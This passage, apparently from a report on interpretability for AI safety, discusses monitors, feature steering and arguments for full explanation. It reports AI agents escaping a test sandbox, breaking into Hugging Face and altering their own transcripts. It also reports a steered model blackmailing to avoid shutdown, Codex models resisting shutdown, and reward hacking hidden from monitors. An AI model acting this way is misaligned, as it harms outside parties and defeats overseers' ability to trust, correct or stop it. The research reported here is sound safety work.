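Training rewards descriptions from which the vector can be rebuilt, but does not explicitly reward them for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, objects that nobody can trace which part of the activation produced a given description, and that the tool may invent the thoughts it is supposed to detect. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools of this kind, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

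Incomplete explanations can still be useful alongside other checks. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful runs and their misses are independent, only 1% get past both. If they miss the same runs, the second catches nothing new. Monitors that read activations and monitors that read text probably fail for different reasons, which is a reason to use both even when neither is very good.

Investigators of an incident already know which run was harmful, but they need access to the model. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the outside investigators were METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days on site and relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the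 agents' message board. The agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

According to Henry, nobody examined the model's internal activity. An easier safeguard than interpretability was also missing. OpenAI says the monitor it now uses to read written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach, had it been running.

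### Predicting the effect of a change

An explanation that fits a past run may still fail to predict what happens when someone changes the model. In a small experiment in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), two transcoder features both responded to the word "green" and promoted similar tokens on the question "What is the color of grass?" Suppressing one changed the model's answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect. Someone who had only labelled both features "green" would have wrongly expected the second suppression to change the answer too.

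The two features differ in which features they feed. The researchers ranked these connections by weight and co-activation, as Ameisen and colleagues had. The first feature connects to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The second connects mostly to features for the numerical colour codes used in programming. If that is its role, suppressing it should affect the answer to a question about the code for green. When the researchers suppressed it, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

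The researchers then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature affects the answer when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, on a scale where 0 is a perfect ranking and guessing gives 0.5. Claude scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, and 0.355 when it also saw the tokens each feature promotes and its later connections. In a group of five, these scores put the right feature in an average place of 2.8 and 2.4, so even with the fuller description Claude still often picks the wrong one.

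The method also worked on a case more relevant to safety. In one test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Several of the model's features related to desperation looked alike, but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Amplifying that feature led the model to blackmail, while amplifying the others had no effect. This was one scenario, and an amplified feature can cause behaviour that it would not cause at its normal strength.

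Predicting the effect of training is harder because the weights change. Google DeepMind describes a project that compared a model before and after it was trained to reason at length. The two versions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back over its work. The original model could do this fairly well once something prompted it to. A hybrid in which the original model wrote the text and the trained model only signalled when to go back recovered a substantial part of the trained model's performance. Training seems to have taught the model when to use an ability it already had. An explanation of the original model that kept only its most influential parts might well have omitted that ability.

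Researchers can sometimes steer training without such a forecast. In another project, every training example contained a misleading cue that the researchers could not remove from the data. They found the directions in the activations that represented the unwanted concept and removed them during training, which kept the model from learning to rely on it. They needed to know about only that concept, but they had to identify it in advance.

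### The case for a complete account

Four days after DeepMind's post, a member of OpenAI's interpretability team defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The post compares today's experiments on models to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment yields a little information, and the combined results can be misleading. A proper debugger shows the programmer many wrong assumptions at once. The author thinks this advantage matters most for questions that outward behaviour cannot settle, such as whether a model is scheming.

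The second argument is that fixes found by trial and error may stop working when models change. The Codex models that still resisted shutdown are a mild example, and future systems may differ from current ones much more than Codex does from Gemini. Developers who know why a safety method works can better predict which changes would break it.

The author also disputes that the goal is too vague to measure. The strictest tests so far give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so there is plenty of room to show progress. The author points to weight-sparse networks, which need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for a behaviour about as complex as the Mary-and-John task. GPT-2 small's circuit for that task uses 26 whole heads of 64 channels each. The author hopes to build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, and to use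 what they learn from it to build the next one, but concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

One reader replied that it almost certainly is. Answering a question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure in the network overturns the answer, and models contain far too much detail for that. Even good approximate arguments run into self-repair and components that work against the answer. Another reader defended the goal by pointing to the risk of training on a partial signal, since rewarding a model for not triggering a monitor also rewards it for hiding the behaviour from the monitor. Better understanding might let developers correct the cause instead. Goodfire's suggestions avoid some of this risk, since they include pausing a run when the probe detects reward hacking and repairing the flawed tasks that encourage it.

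There are also new reasons for optimism. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that they can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on a Stanford University website, argues that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than the organisms biologists study.

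The strongest reason to keep explaining a network is that rare failures may come from the part nobody has explained. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If the original loss was 2 nats per token, the average increase was 0.058 nats. That increase could be spread evenly, in which case the removed activations hardly matter anywhere, or it could all fall on one token in a hundred. The loss on each of those tokens would then rise by 5.8 nats, which means the model's probability for the right token would drop by a factor of about 330. The average is the same in both cases, so anyone looking for rare failures would need to see the tokens with the largest increases.
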